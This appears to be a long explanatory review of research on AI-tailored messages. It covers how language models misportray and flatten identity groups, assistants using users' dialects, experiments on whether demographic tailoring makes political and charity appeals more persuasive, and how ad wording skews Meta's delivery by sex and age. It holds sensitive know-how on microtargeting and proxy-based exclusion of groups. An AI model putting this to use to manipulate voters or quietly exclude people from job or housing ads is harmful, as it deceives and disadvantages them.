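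Some of the messages look faintly demeaning. Llama seems to have sometimes taken "pro-energy" to mean physical vitality. For women over 65 in the Northeast, it listed the benefits as "mobility and reduced fatigue". For a young man, it wrote that pro-energy habits would "supercharge your life". Neither message makes sense as an argument for oil and gas, but the reader's age evidently affected what the model wrote.

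A portrayal can also do harm without being negative. *Unequal Voices* (2025) argues that models may show dominant groups in the full range of human life but marginalised groups in only a few settings. For example, models may place queer people in medical settings by default. A milder case is an older woman who receives letters that are pleasant but always mention grandchildren, which she may not have.

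### How models misportray and flatten groups

To find out whether a model portrays a group accurately, researchers have to ask the group's members. For *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities, including Black women, baby boomers and people with impaired vision. Members of a group answered open-ended questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models available in 2023, including GPT-4, then answered each question 100 times in the persona of a member of each group.

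Wang and colleagues call it *misportrayal* when a model's answers resemble the outsiders' imitations more than the members' own answers. They measured resemblance in six ways for each of the four models, giving 24 comparisons per identity. When asked what it is like to belong to the group in America today, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The effect disappeared on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a post was offensive.

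For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote about "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", which is a sighted person's idea of what someone who has impaired vision would bring up.

Wang and colleagues also found *flattening*, meaning that a model's answers varied less than those of the group's real members, in all four models and on nearly every measure. When the team sorted the answers into five options, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of them in 100 attempts. When answering about being non-binary, the models repeatedly described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, as if everyone used the same pronouns. A real participant, who uses both "he" and "they", called the matter "a bit complicated".

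Both faults plausibly come from training. People seldom state their own identity when they write, so text that mentions "a blind person" is often written by a sighted person. Training also rewards a model for predicting the most likely text, which favours what people most often write about a group over the range of views its members hold. Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. Giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" usually brought its answers closer to those of Black participants. Raising the *temperature*, which makes word choice more random, added some variety, but GPT-4 began producing gibberish before its answers were as varied as those of real people.

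They predicted that newer models would not easily escape these problems, and so far they seem to have been right. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on American and international survey questions. Political leaning explains about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but it explained up to 67 per cent in the models' answers. This fits with flattening, because if a model makes all conservatives sound alike, being conservative will seem to predict a person's views far better than it does. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one.

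Such errors affect targeting as well as tailoring. Chen and colleagues tested what would happen if a team used the models' answers to decide which group to address. The answers made the gaps between groups look two to four times too large, and the team would have picked the wrong group in at least half of the cases.

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports that demographic profiles helped five of seven models predict a group's average values, but pulled their predictions for individuals towards the group's typical member. Giving the models real dialogue history reduced this pull in all seven. A clinic that has a patient's earlier messages should therefore rely on them more than on her age.

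These studies asked models to speak or answer as members of a group, whereas the models in Islam's study wrote to one. Models seem to be better at writing to a group, which doesn't require impersonating its members. But a model still needs some idea of the readers to decide what will interest them, and if that idea is an outsider's caricature, the letter will probably reflect it.

### Answering people in their own dialect

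*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether people want a model to sound like them. The participants were 498 Black Americans who speak African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation, and 487 LGBTQ+ people who use queer slang. The main analysis covers the 399 African American English speakers and 406 LGBTQ+ participants who noticed that one of the assistants was using their dialect or slang.

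Each participant watched two short videos and answered ten difficult questions about each, such as what colour watch a woman was wearing. For one video, an assistant offered help in standard American English, and for the other it used the participant's own dialect or slang. Participants saw only the opening words of its reply, not the answer itself, so they had to judge the assistant by its language. The standard version might begin "I'd be happy to help you with that, I believe it's", and the African American English version "I'm wit it, think it's". Participants then chose whether to use the assistant's answer or work it out themselves.

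Speakers of African American English accepted help from the standard English assistant 72.0 per cent of the time and from the dialect assistant 68.4 per cent of the time, a small but statistically significant difference. They also trusted the standard assistant more and found it less frustrating, and about 70 per cent preferred it. Users of queer slang accepted help from the standard assistant 71.2 per cent of the time and from the slang assistant 68.7 per cent of the time. The paper's abstract describes this as greater reliance on standard English too, but the difference was not statistically significant. These users found the slang assistant more frustrating but felt more as though someone was there, and they split about evenly on which assistant they preferred.

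The comments were just as divided. One participant wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" Another wrote, "Even people who use LGBTQ slang don't talk like that constantly." A Black participant disliked the idea of an AI using such language, especially if the programmer wasn't Black.

Participants may have been rejecting a poor imitation of their dialect, or a slightly ruder assistant, so the findings don't show that Black Americans don't want to hear their dialect from a machine. GPT-4 wrote the dialect phrases, and Basoah and colleagues kept those that at least four out of five checkers associated with African American English. The checkers came from the general public, so this process favoured phrases that outsiders would recognise, which is roughly how Wang and colleagues define misportrayal. The translation also lost some of the courtesy, as "I'd be happy to help you with that" became "I'm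 wit it".

*DialectLLM* (2026) suggests that the assistant's role matters too. Native speakers of six varieties of English compared two replies in their own dialect, one written as a user would talk and the other as an assistant might. The share of comparisons in which they preferred the assistant's version ranged from 53 per cent for Indian English to 99 per cent for Irish English. Some complained that the user's version was too informal for an assistant. Patients may likewise want a clinic to understand how they talk without wanting it to talk the same way.

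*DiaLLM* (2026), a project that trained models on 18 varieties of English, argues that speakers should have the option of a reply in their own variety, even though not all of them need one. A clinic could offer this without having to guess anyone's race from their writing, by replying in plain standard English and switching when a patient asks.

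## Does a message tailored to a group persuade it more?

People can like a message written for them without changing their minds, so researchers need to measure opinions to find out whether it persuaded them. In the usual experiment, they randomly give some people a tailored message and others a good general one, then ask everyone the same questions. They compare it with a general message because almost any competent argument moves opinion a little compared with reading nothing. A campaign or clinic needs to know how much tailoring adds to a message it could have sent to everyone.

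### True profiles, false profiles and no profile

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran this kind of experiment with 8,587 Americans. Participants reported their age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. Hackenburg and Margetts then randomly assigned each person to one of four issues (digital privacy, sanctions on China, NATO or renewable energy) and one of four conditions.

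In the true-profile condition, GPT-4 received between one and nine of the participant's answers and wrote about 200 words to persuade that person of a position on the issue. In the false-profile condition, it received the same instruction but the wrong answers, so a religious woman of 70 might read a message meant for a young atheist. In the no-profile condition, GPT-4 received no information about the reader and wrote a message meant to persuade anyone. A control group read no message.

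The false profile shows whether matching the message to the reader makes a difference. A message for a 60-year-old farmer might mention harvests and the price of diesel, and it might beat a general message only because concrete details are more interesting. If so, it would work equally well on a 25-year-old teacher, and the farmer's profile would have helped only by supplying those details.

Everyone then answered five questions about the position. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of message raised average support above the control group's.

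| Issue | True profile | False profile | No profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Average (weighted by precision) | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average, the messages with a true profile were slightly less persuasive than the general ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). They were significantly less persuasive on China and NATO. None of the messages worked on renewable energy, which most participants already supported.

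On NATO, messages based on people's true profiles moved them almost five points more than messages based on false ones, but the general message moved them more than either. Tailoring to the right person seems mainly to have avoided the loss of persuasion caused by tailoring to the wrong one. On digital privacy, true and false profiles had practically the same effect.

Giving GPT-4 more facts didn't help much either. Each additional fact added 0.13 points on average, which was not statistically significant, and no single fact was more useful than the others. People aged 46 or over responded more to tailored messages than younger people did, but this was the only significant difference among six ways of dividing the participants, so it may be due to chance.

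One possible reason for these results is that GPT-4 barely tailored its messages. Participants detected only a little tailoring. Those who read a message based on their true profile were 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of the general one to say it would best persuade someone "somewhat similar" to them. GPT-4 was also told, as it might be in a real campaign, not to mention the profile or let readers notice the tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts tested only one model and one way of instructing it, on a sample that leaned liberal, and they expected later systems might do better.

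Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result with a different design. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on politics in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view, and did so in one of four ways:

- a single general message;
- a single message tailored to the person's demographic details and political views;
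- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case directly;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions meant to help people talk themselves round.

Every approach except the interview about immigration shifted opinion significantly, typically by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The tailored message had no clear advantage over the general one. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 1.5 to 2 points, so tailoring could still have a small benefit, but not the large one that campaign consultants advertise.

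Argyle and colleagues also compared the text of the tailored and general messages. The wording differed, but when GPT-4o, a later model, summarised each message's main argument in a sentence, the summaries overlapped heavily. GPT-4 had mostly kept the argument and changed its presentation.

### Tailoring to personality

In a letter about the 2024 experiment, the psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argued that tailoring messages to "simple sociodemographics" such as age and party was bound to disappoint, and that tailoring to richer psychological traits works better.

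In seven experiments, researchers had ChatGPT write messages for people with particular personalities or moral values. Extraverts, for example, tended to prefer an iPhone advertisement written for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" to one for someone "reserved and quiet". Of 33 tests, 30 pointed in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Tailoring to openness and extraversion produced some of the significant results, but tailoring to agreeableness produced none.

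Most of those experiments, however, compared a matching message with one written for somebody else. The NATO result shows that a message based on a true profile can beat one based on a false profile and still lose to a general message. Only the last experiment included a general advertisement. It used 297 people whose personalities the researchers already knew from earlier studies. People who first saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who first saw a general one, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. The uncertainty range for the $117 is wide, from about $5 to more than $200, and nobody had to pay anything. For Nike trainers, personalisation made no significant difference to either measure.

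Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, report four studies that also found an advantage for political advertisements tailored to personality. Again, finding an advertisement persuasive is different from changing one's mind. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on chatbots that adapt to a user's bodily signals, cites experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently affect how much they gave to charity.

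Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, make the same point about measurement. They also defend their choice of facts on the grounds that party, race, age and gender shape political attitudes, and that real campaigns have this information about voters but rarely have personality scores. They agree that a single null result doesn't show that AI tailoring can't work, and claim only that it isn't guaranteed to.

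In one of the personality experiments, researchers told some of the 471 participants that an AI had written the advertisements, and told others that it had written them for particular personalities. Neither disclosure significantly changed people's preference for advertisements that matched their own personality. If manipulation has to be hidden, a label such as "we wrote this for people like you" might stop a message from being manipulative without making it less effective.

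### Live debates with GPT-4

The figure people most often quote in favour of tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people each debated either another person or GPT-4 in short, timed debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

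When GPT-4 had this profile, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 per cent higher than in debates between two people without profiles (95 per cent confidence interval: 26.0 to 160.7 per cent). This doesn't mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81 per cent of people, or that it raised agreement by 81 percentage points. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose that 30 in 100 people would finish a debate with a human above a certain level of agreement:

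odds with a human opponent = 30 / 70 ≈ 0.43

odds with GPT-4 and a profile = 0.43 × 1.812 ≈ 0.78

chance with GPT-4 and a profile = 0.78 / (1 + 0.78) ≈ 44 per cent

The increase is 14 percentage points. If only 10 in 100 people would have reached that level of agreement with a human opponent, the same change in odds would add about 7 points. In Salvi and colleagues' more intuitive summary, GPT-4 with a profile was more persuasive than a human 64.4 per cent of the time when the two were not equally persuasive.

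The 81.2 per cent figure also combines two changes, because it compares GPT-4 with a profile to humans without one. GPT-4 without a profile had odds 21.9 per cent higher than the humans, but the difference was not statistically significant. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.487, so the profile raised GPT-4's odds by an estimated 48.7 per cent.

The original article reported this gain as significant, with a p-value of 0.04, because of a calculation error. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected the p-value to 0.07 in *Author Correction*, with a confidence interval for the gain from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent. They now say that they "cannot conclusively establish" from this comparison that a profile gives GPT-4 an additional advantage. Their best estimate still favours tailoring by a fair amount, but it is very imprecise because each of the four main conditions had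 only 150 debates. Human debaters gained nothing detectable from the profile and may have done slightly worse with it.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), published a month after the correction, still treats 81.2 per cent as the effect of personalisation and describes a "consensus" that personalisation is decisive. Its experiment therefore personalises every persuasive text and leaves only the neutral control texts general, so it cannot test whether personalisation makes a text more persuasive.

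The available meta-analysis of experiments on AI and human persuaders doesn't show whether tailoring a message to a group makes it more persuasive either. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people. Only one comparison, from the GPT-4 debates, involved personalisation.

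### A test with 77,000 people

An effect of half a percentage point is too small to detect in an experiment with a few hundred people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with statements on the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

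Personalisation in these experiments went well beyond demographics. In the first of three studies, the model received the participant's rating of the issue and a written explanation of it. The later studies added nine facts, including age, gender, education and party. Hackenburg and colleagues used these facts to fine-tune some models and to train a *reward model*, which predicts which of several draft replies will persuade the participant most, so that the system can send that one.

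Across all methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any study. Tailoring therefore seems to work, but the average conversation shifted opinion by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for roughly a twentieth of the effect.

Other changes made a much bigger difference, as the table shows.

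| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Training the model with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (two open Llama models) | 2.32 |
| Replacing GPT-4o of August 2024 with the version of March 2025 | 3.50 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 |

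The rows come from different sets of models, so the ranking is only approximate. For example, the reward model's advantage on commercial models was just 0.63 points, not much more than the benefit of personalisation. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed only in how OpenAI had finished their training. A campaign would have gained about eight times as much from switching to the newer version, released seven months later, as from compiling a profile of every voter.

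Hackenburg and colleagues also randomised the models' rhetorical strategy. Persuasion researchers often recommend *moral reframing*, fitting an argument to the audience's moral values, but it did significantly worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Supplying many facts worked best, and each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

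The facts were often wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. A general message full of dubious statistics is therefore probably a bigger danger to a voter than a truthful one written for her age group.

### Testing on donations with GPT-4.5

The experiments so far mostly measured opinions and mostly tailored messages to individuals. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested appeals written for groups and measured donations of real money. The study divided Americans into 24 groups by age, gender, political leaning and whether they were religious. Each participant read six short social media posts asking for money for charities, three written by GPT-4.5 and three by people. Each set of three had one general post, one written for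 the participant's own group and one written for a contrasting group. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man might see a post written for a young, left-wing woman with no religion.

The first experiment, with 658 participants, found a penalty for posts written for the wrong group but no advantage for posts written for the right one. The second, with 642 participants, found a gain from tailoring. A change in the human writers may partly explain the difference. In the first experiment they were behavioural science students and graduates writing for many kinds of people, while in the second they were ordinary Americans writing for their own group, with a financial incentive to raise as much as possible. In both experiments, posts by GPT-4.5 raised more than posts by people, though the absolute differences were small.

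Each participant also had only ten cents to divide between themselves and six charities, so giving away two cents was not much of a sacrifice. Still, the penalty in the first experiment resembles the NATO result, and it matters to anyone with poor data. A charity that guesses supporters' religion from their surnames will sometimes send the wrong version, and the resulting losses could easily cancel a modest gain from its correct guesses.

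### Why tailoring usually adds so little

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes the findings on personalisation as conflicting and suggests that the experiments differ in how they use personal information. Some of the conflict also disappears when the studies are grouped by what they compared the tailored message with. A tailored message often does better than one written for someone else. It sometimes gets better ratings than a general message, but it rarely changes opinions much more than a good general message does. It is not yet clear why this last effect is so small.

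One possible reason tailoring adds little is that demographics predict an individual's opinions poorly, as political leaning did with Americans' confidence in banks. But this can't be the whole explanation, because personalisation also added less than a point in the British experiments, where the models didn't have to infer opinions from age or party because participants had stated and explained them.

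Models may instead have enough information about readers but use it badly. In the University of Oxford's *Effectiveness of large language models in political microtargeting assessed in new study*, Hackenburg says that either tailored text is not very effective in itself or GPT-4 was unable to tailor it properly. The second explanation fits the evidence that models exaggerate the differences between groups and make each group's members sound alike. A message for "a Democrat" that treats all Democrats as alike may put off many of them.

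The best evidence that tailoring can work when done properly comes from a study led by Ben Tappin, which chose messages using test results rather than a model's guesses. The researchers tested political advertisements on the public, then used machine learning to pick the one that each kind of person responded to best. According to MIT News, tailoring to a single attribute, such as party, could be 70 per cent more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. A gain of that size would raise a 2-point shift in opinion to 3.4 points. Hackenburg and Margetts note that the advantage depended on the issue. The result suggests that knowing how a group has reacted to messages is more useful than knowing its label, but the study also differed from the GPT-4 experiments in its messages and issues, so it doesn't test this explanation directly.

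A third explanation is that tailoring adds little when there is already a strong general argument. If there is one very good argument for sanctions on China, a competent writer will use it for everybody, and a tailored version may replace it with a weaker one that seems to suit the reader. This would explain the general message's large lead on that issue. It also fits the finding that tailored and general messages mostly made the same arguments, and the success of plain facts in the British experiments.

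None of these studies tested this explanation directly, by adding the same tailoring to weak and strong messages and comparing the gains. The British results are weak evidence against it, because the gain from personalisation was similar across methods and studies even though some models were much more persuasive than others. The less persuasive models would probably have had more room for improvement, but they may also have been worse at using a profile, which would hide the difference.

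The question matters more as models improve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. If tailoring does add less when general arguments are already strong, a profile of the reader should make even less difference to how persuasive current models are than it did for GPT-4.

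Conversation may also make a profile redundant. A woman might tell a chatbot that she opposes a new cycle lane because her husband uses a wheelchair, a reason that no list of demographics would include. A model without a profile can use this information within the first minute, so a profile gives only a brief advantage. That would explain why personalisation added so little to conversations, but not why it added so little to the single messages that Hackenburg and Margetts tested.

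The evidence is mixed on whether a conversation persuades people more than a single message. In the British experiments, talking to GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a message by it, and talking to GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues found no advantage for six-turn conversations over a single general message, although their study should have been able to detect a gain of three points. Neither comparison isolates the effect of what a model learns by talking. The chatbots in Argyle and colleagues' study also had the participants' profiles, and the conversations in the British experiments lasted longer, contained more facts and gave the model more chances to adapt. To separate these effects, researchers would need something like a false-profile control for conversations, in which people receive equally good replies to somebody else's objections. This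 seems hard to do, because a chatbot that answered objections the person hadn't raised would seem incoherent.

### Whether half a point matters

An average gain of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone shifted by less than half a point, or that one person in a hundred shifted by 43 points while the rest ignored the tailoring. The second case would matter much more in an election or a vaccination campaign. Tailoring with a model is also so cheap that even a small gain could be worth having, particularly for a sender who already holds the data.

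If an average conversation shifts opinion by 9.4 points, reaching 5 per cent more people with a general version produces about as much total change as personalising every conversation. A campaign with limited money might therefore do better to buy a larger audience than to tailor its messages.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the persuasive effect remained. That figure is for the whole conversation, and the part due to personalisation would be extremely hard to detect after a month.

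All these participants had also agreed to take part, and most were paid to read or talk. Outside an experiment, people scroll past messages and close chat windows. PsyPost, reporting on another study of political chatbots, says that the difficulty of getting large numbers of people to use them substantially limits their effect. Tailoring might matter more in getting people to read a message at all, but an experiment that shows everyone a message cannot detect that. A field test of advertisements on Meta's platforms comes closer to measuring this, because people could ignore the ads.

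## Ads written for men, women, the young and the old on Meta's platforms

On Facebook and Instagram, Meta's software decides which ads people see. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, tested AI-tailored text within this system by buying real ads in the United Kingdom. The ads promoted a Guardian article about the GR20, a gruelling hiking trail across Corsica. Missing an article about hiking does little harm, but the same system also delivers ads for jobs, homes and loans.

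### Three kinds of tailoring

El Fraihi and colleagues started with 20 Guardian articles on cities, travel and culture, and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Llama model each write ads for men, women, people aged 18 to 24 and people aged 55 or over. The results were inconsistent. Some ads addressed the group by name, while others showed no sign of tailoring, and more detailed instructions barely helped. The researchers therefore sorted the tailoring they had seen into three kinds and asked the models for each kind separately.

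- *Linguistic* tailoring changes the tone or the form of address. The ad for older people began "Fellow adventurers (55+)", and the one for women began "Women, escape the everyday!"
- *Conceptual* tailoring adds themes that are not in the article. The ad for women called every step of the trail "a testament to resilience and empowerment".
- *Contextual* tailoring emphasises something already in the article. The ad for young adults asked "Tired of feeling burnt out?" and described how the writer had recovered on the trail.

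This second round produced 780 ads, including 60 general ones. GPT-4o scored them all, with persuasiveness counting for 60 per cent of the score, and the team used the best-scoring ads for the Corsica article. GPT-4o had itself written seven of the 13 ads chosen.

The three kinds of ad overlap. The conceptual ad for men describes the trail as "Perfect for men seeking a transformative experience", which identifies its audience as plainly as any linguistic ad. The contextual ads for men and women are nearly identical. Both invite the reader to "Escape the mental grind", though the men's ad mentions "rugged terrain" and the women's ad mentions "solitude". It's safer to treat the results as findings about 13 ads for one article than about three general methods.

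### Tailoring brought no consistent gain in engagement

In the live test, each of the four groups had its own campaign with five versions of the ad: a picture without text, the general text and the three tailored texts. Each version had a budget of €20 a day for three days. Meta's system optimized for engagement (likes, shares, comments, saves and similar actions). The table shows the percentage of people reached who engaged.

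| Readers | Picture only | General text | Linguistic | Conceptual | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Aged 18–24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Aged 55 and over | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

Tailored texts did better than the general text in eight of the 12 comparisons, worse in three and the same in one. Only conceptual tailoring beat the general text in every group, by one to five points. Linguistic tailoring beat the general text by six points among women and young adults, but trailed it by two points among men and five among older people. Among women, a picture with no words did about as well as any of the texts.

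El Fraihi and colleagues found that no kind of tailoring had a significant overall effect. But their statistical model compared each version with the picture alone, so they didn't directly test whether a tailored text works better than a good general one.

The paper's account of older adults also doesn't quite match its own table. El Fraihi and colleagues write that linguistic tailoring significantly reduced older people's engagement, and suggest that some tailoring may do worse than no text at all. In the table, the linguistically tailored ad did slightly better than the picture alone (14 per cent against 13) and clearly worse only than the ads with other texts. This may be because the model seems to combine all four campaigns, since it covers 12,586 people and the campaigns together reached about 12,700. If so, its "older adults" include people over 55 who saw ads addressed to women or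 to men, and their reactions are not evidence of how well "Fellow adventurers (55+)" worked.

None of these comparisons is a true randomised trial. Meta's A/B testing tool splits the audience into separate groups, one for each version, but the delivery algorithm chooses who sees the ad within each group. If it shows the linguistic ad to women who like almost everything they see, that ad will look more engaging than it is. El Fraihi and colleagues acknowledge this and present their figures as the results an advertiser would get in practice, not as the effect of the words on a reader.

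An advertiser might still have a reason to tailor ads. In every group, a tailored text had the lowest cost per engagement, by one to three cents. An advertiser who runs several versions and keeps the cheapest would therefore end up with tailored ads, even if readers didn't like them any better.

### What people said they preferred

El Fraihi and colleagues also surveyed 800 people in the UK, 200 from each group, using the same ads. Each participant saw the general text and the three texts written for their group. They chose the one that appealed to them most, the one they thought would appeal most to people like them, and the one they would be most likely to engage with online.

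Men, women and young adults chose the general text most often on all three questions. About 42 per cent of both men and women, and 37 per cent of young adults, found it the most appealing. Yet it had been the least engaging version for women and young adults in the live test.

By contrast, only 14.5 per cent of older people found the general text the most appealing, while 28.5 per cent chose the conceptual ad, which talked about rediscovering "the thrill of adventure" and never mentioned age. But when asked what *other* people like them would prefer, 37.5 per cent chose the ad addressed to "Fellow adventurers (55+)", which was the least engaging of the four texts among older people on Meta. Older people seem to have held the same stereotype of their peers that appeared in the model's text. A charity that asks a few pensioners what pensioners like could easily choose a less engaging ad for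 the same reason.

### The text changed who saw the ad

To test delivery, El Fraihi and colleagues limited the audience only to the United Kingdom and let Meta decide who there saw the ads. They ran 30 identical copies of each text for 12 hours, always with the same picture, link and budget. The baseline was a picture without text. The table gives the median shares of people reached who were men, who were aged 18 to 24, and who were aged 55 or over.

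| Text written for | Share measured | Picture only | Linguistic | Conceptual | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Men | 62.7% | 64.2% | 62.4% | 61.9% |
| Women | Men | 62.7% | 54.4% | 58.9% | 58.7% |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 18–24 | 40.9% | 41.1% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| Aged 55 and over | Aged 55 and over | 14.1% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 14.7% |

Even without text, Meta showed the ad mostly to men. El Fraihi and colleagues suspect that the system associates news articles with men and that men are cheaper to reach. All three texts written for women significantly reduced the share of men in the audience, the linguistic one by more than eight percentage points. Among the texts written for men, only the linguistic one had a significant effect, and it was small.

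The contextual text raised the share of young adults by about eight points. El Fraihi and colleagues report that the conceptual text had no significant effect on young adults, although a rise from 40.9 to 45.7 per cent among this many people would normally be significant. They publish medians, so their tests may have used slightly different figures.

Two of the texts written for older people had the opposite of the intended effect. The linguistic and conceptual versions cut the share of people reached who were over 55 from 14.1 per cent, for the picture alone, to about 8 per cent. The number of older people reached fell too. The picture alone reached roughly 530 people over 55 out of 3,748, and the linguistic ad reached about 390 out of 4,826.

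El Fraihi and colleagues suggest that Meta's system had already classed the article as a poor match for older users, and that adding cues about age could not overcome this. That may be right, but the delivery test compared the targeted texts with a picture alone, not with a general text. Any text urging people to attempt "Europe's toughest trek" might have moved the ad towards younger users. The contextual version for older people kept their share at 14.7 per cent, so adding text did not by itself lower it, but a test of one article can't show which words did. An article about a museum exhibition or a river cruise might have produced a very different result.

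### How wording becomes a proxy

Meta's system used the ads' text to direct them to women, without being told to. It did this through the auction it runs whenever there is space for an ad on someone's screen. The auction takes into account how much the advertiser will pay, how likely the person is to engage, and the quality of the ad. The likelihood of engagement depends partly on the ad's wording.

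Leaving quality aside, suppose an advertiser will pay €1 for each engagement. Meta predicts that 4 per cent of both men and women will engage with the general text, so showing it to anyone is worth 4 cents, and it beats a rival ad worth 3.5 cents. The advertiser then changes the opening to "Women, escape the everyday!", and the predictions become 5 per cent for women and 3 per cent for men. The ad is now worth 5 cents for a woman and 3 cents for a man, so women still see it but men see the rival's ad instead.

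The ad's wording has become a proxy for sex, much as a postcode can stand in for race, except that the sorting happens inside Meta's system and the advertiser may never notice. The advertiser's choice of goal also affects who sees the ad. According to *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (2024), Meta offers 11 objectives, and choosing likes and comments favours people who tend to react, while choosing reach aims to show the ad to as many people as possible. Selecting an audience gives advertisers less control than it used to, because Meta's newer "Advantage+" system can treat their preferred ages and sexes as suggestions.

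This problem predates language models, since a copywriter can also write "Women, escape the everyday!" Language models make it easy to produce hundreds of versions, each with its own effect on who sees the ad, and to keep whichever performs best. An advertiser doing this could exclude a group by accident, or do it on purpose and point to audience settings that include everyone.

People who aren't shown an ad for a travel article miss a good read, but ads for jobs, homes and credit offer things that people need and often have to compete for. A woman who never sees a job ad doesn't apply, so the employer has no rejection to explain, and she can't complain because she doesn't know the ad exists.

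### Biased delivery before language models

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) showed that Facebook delivered their job ads to audiences that differed by gender and race, though they had not asked it to. They ran groups of ads that had the same target audience and differed only in a chosen feature, such as the job on offer. The audience for their lumber job ads was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85 per cent female, and the audience for taxi company ads was about 75 per cent Black.

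The shifts in the Corsica experiment are much smaller, but the results aren't directly comparable. A lumber ad has a picture and a subject that most people associate with men, whereas El Fraihi and colleagues kept both the same and changed only the text.

By then, American civil rights groups and regulators had begun to force changes. In a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from choosing the age, sex or postcode of the audience for housing, job and credit ads. The settlement limited how advertisers could target these ads but not how Facebook delivered them, which the lumber ads showed to be a separate problem.

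The Justice Department addressed ad delivery in June 2022, when it sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and settled at the same time. Meta agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act, and to retire a tool that found people resembling an advertiser's existing customers. It also agreed to build what became its *variance reduction system*. While a housing ad is running, the system compares the sex and estimated race of the people who have seen it with those of everyone eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to narrow the gap. Meta said it would extend the system to job and credit ads.

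Most users never tell Meta their race, so the system has to estimate it from proxies such as surname and location. *Into the Unknown* (2026) is about reducing skewed delivery when demographic data is missing. Narrowing a gap also doesn't necessarily help anyone. If a housing ad reaches too few women, the system can show it to more women or to fewer men, and only the first gives a woman a better chance of finding a flat. The settlement provided for court oversight only until June 2026.

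The settlement did not cover education ads. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) reports that Meta showed for-profit colleges' ads to a larger share of Black users than comparable ads for public universities. Meta doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers inferred it from location. They built audiences in which, for example, everyone from one region was Black and everyone from another was white, then checked Meta's report on where people saw the ad. To keep the ads neutral, they used a picture of the campus or the college's logo, without faces. They also tested realistic ads from the colleges' own campaigns to see whether the cues in them increased the skew.

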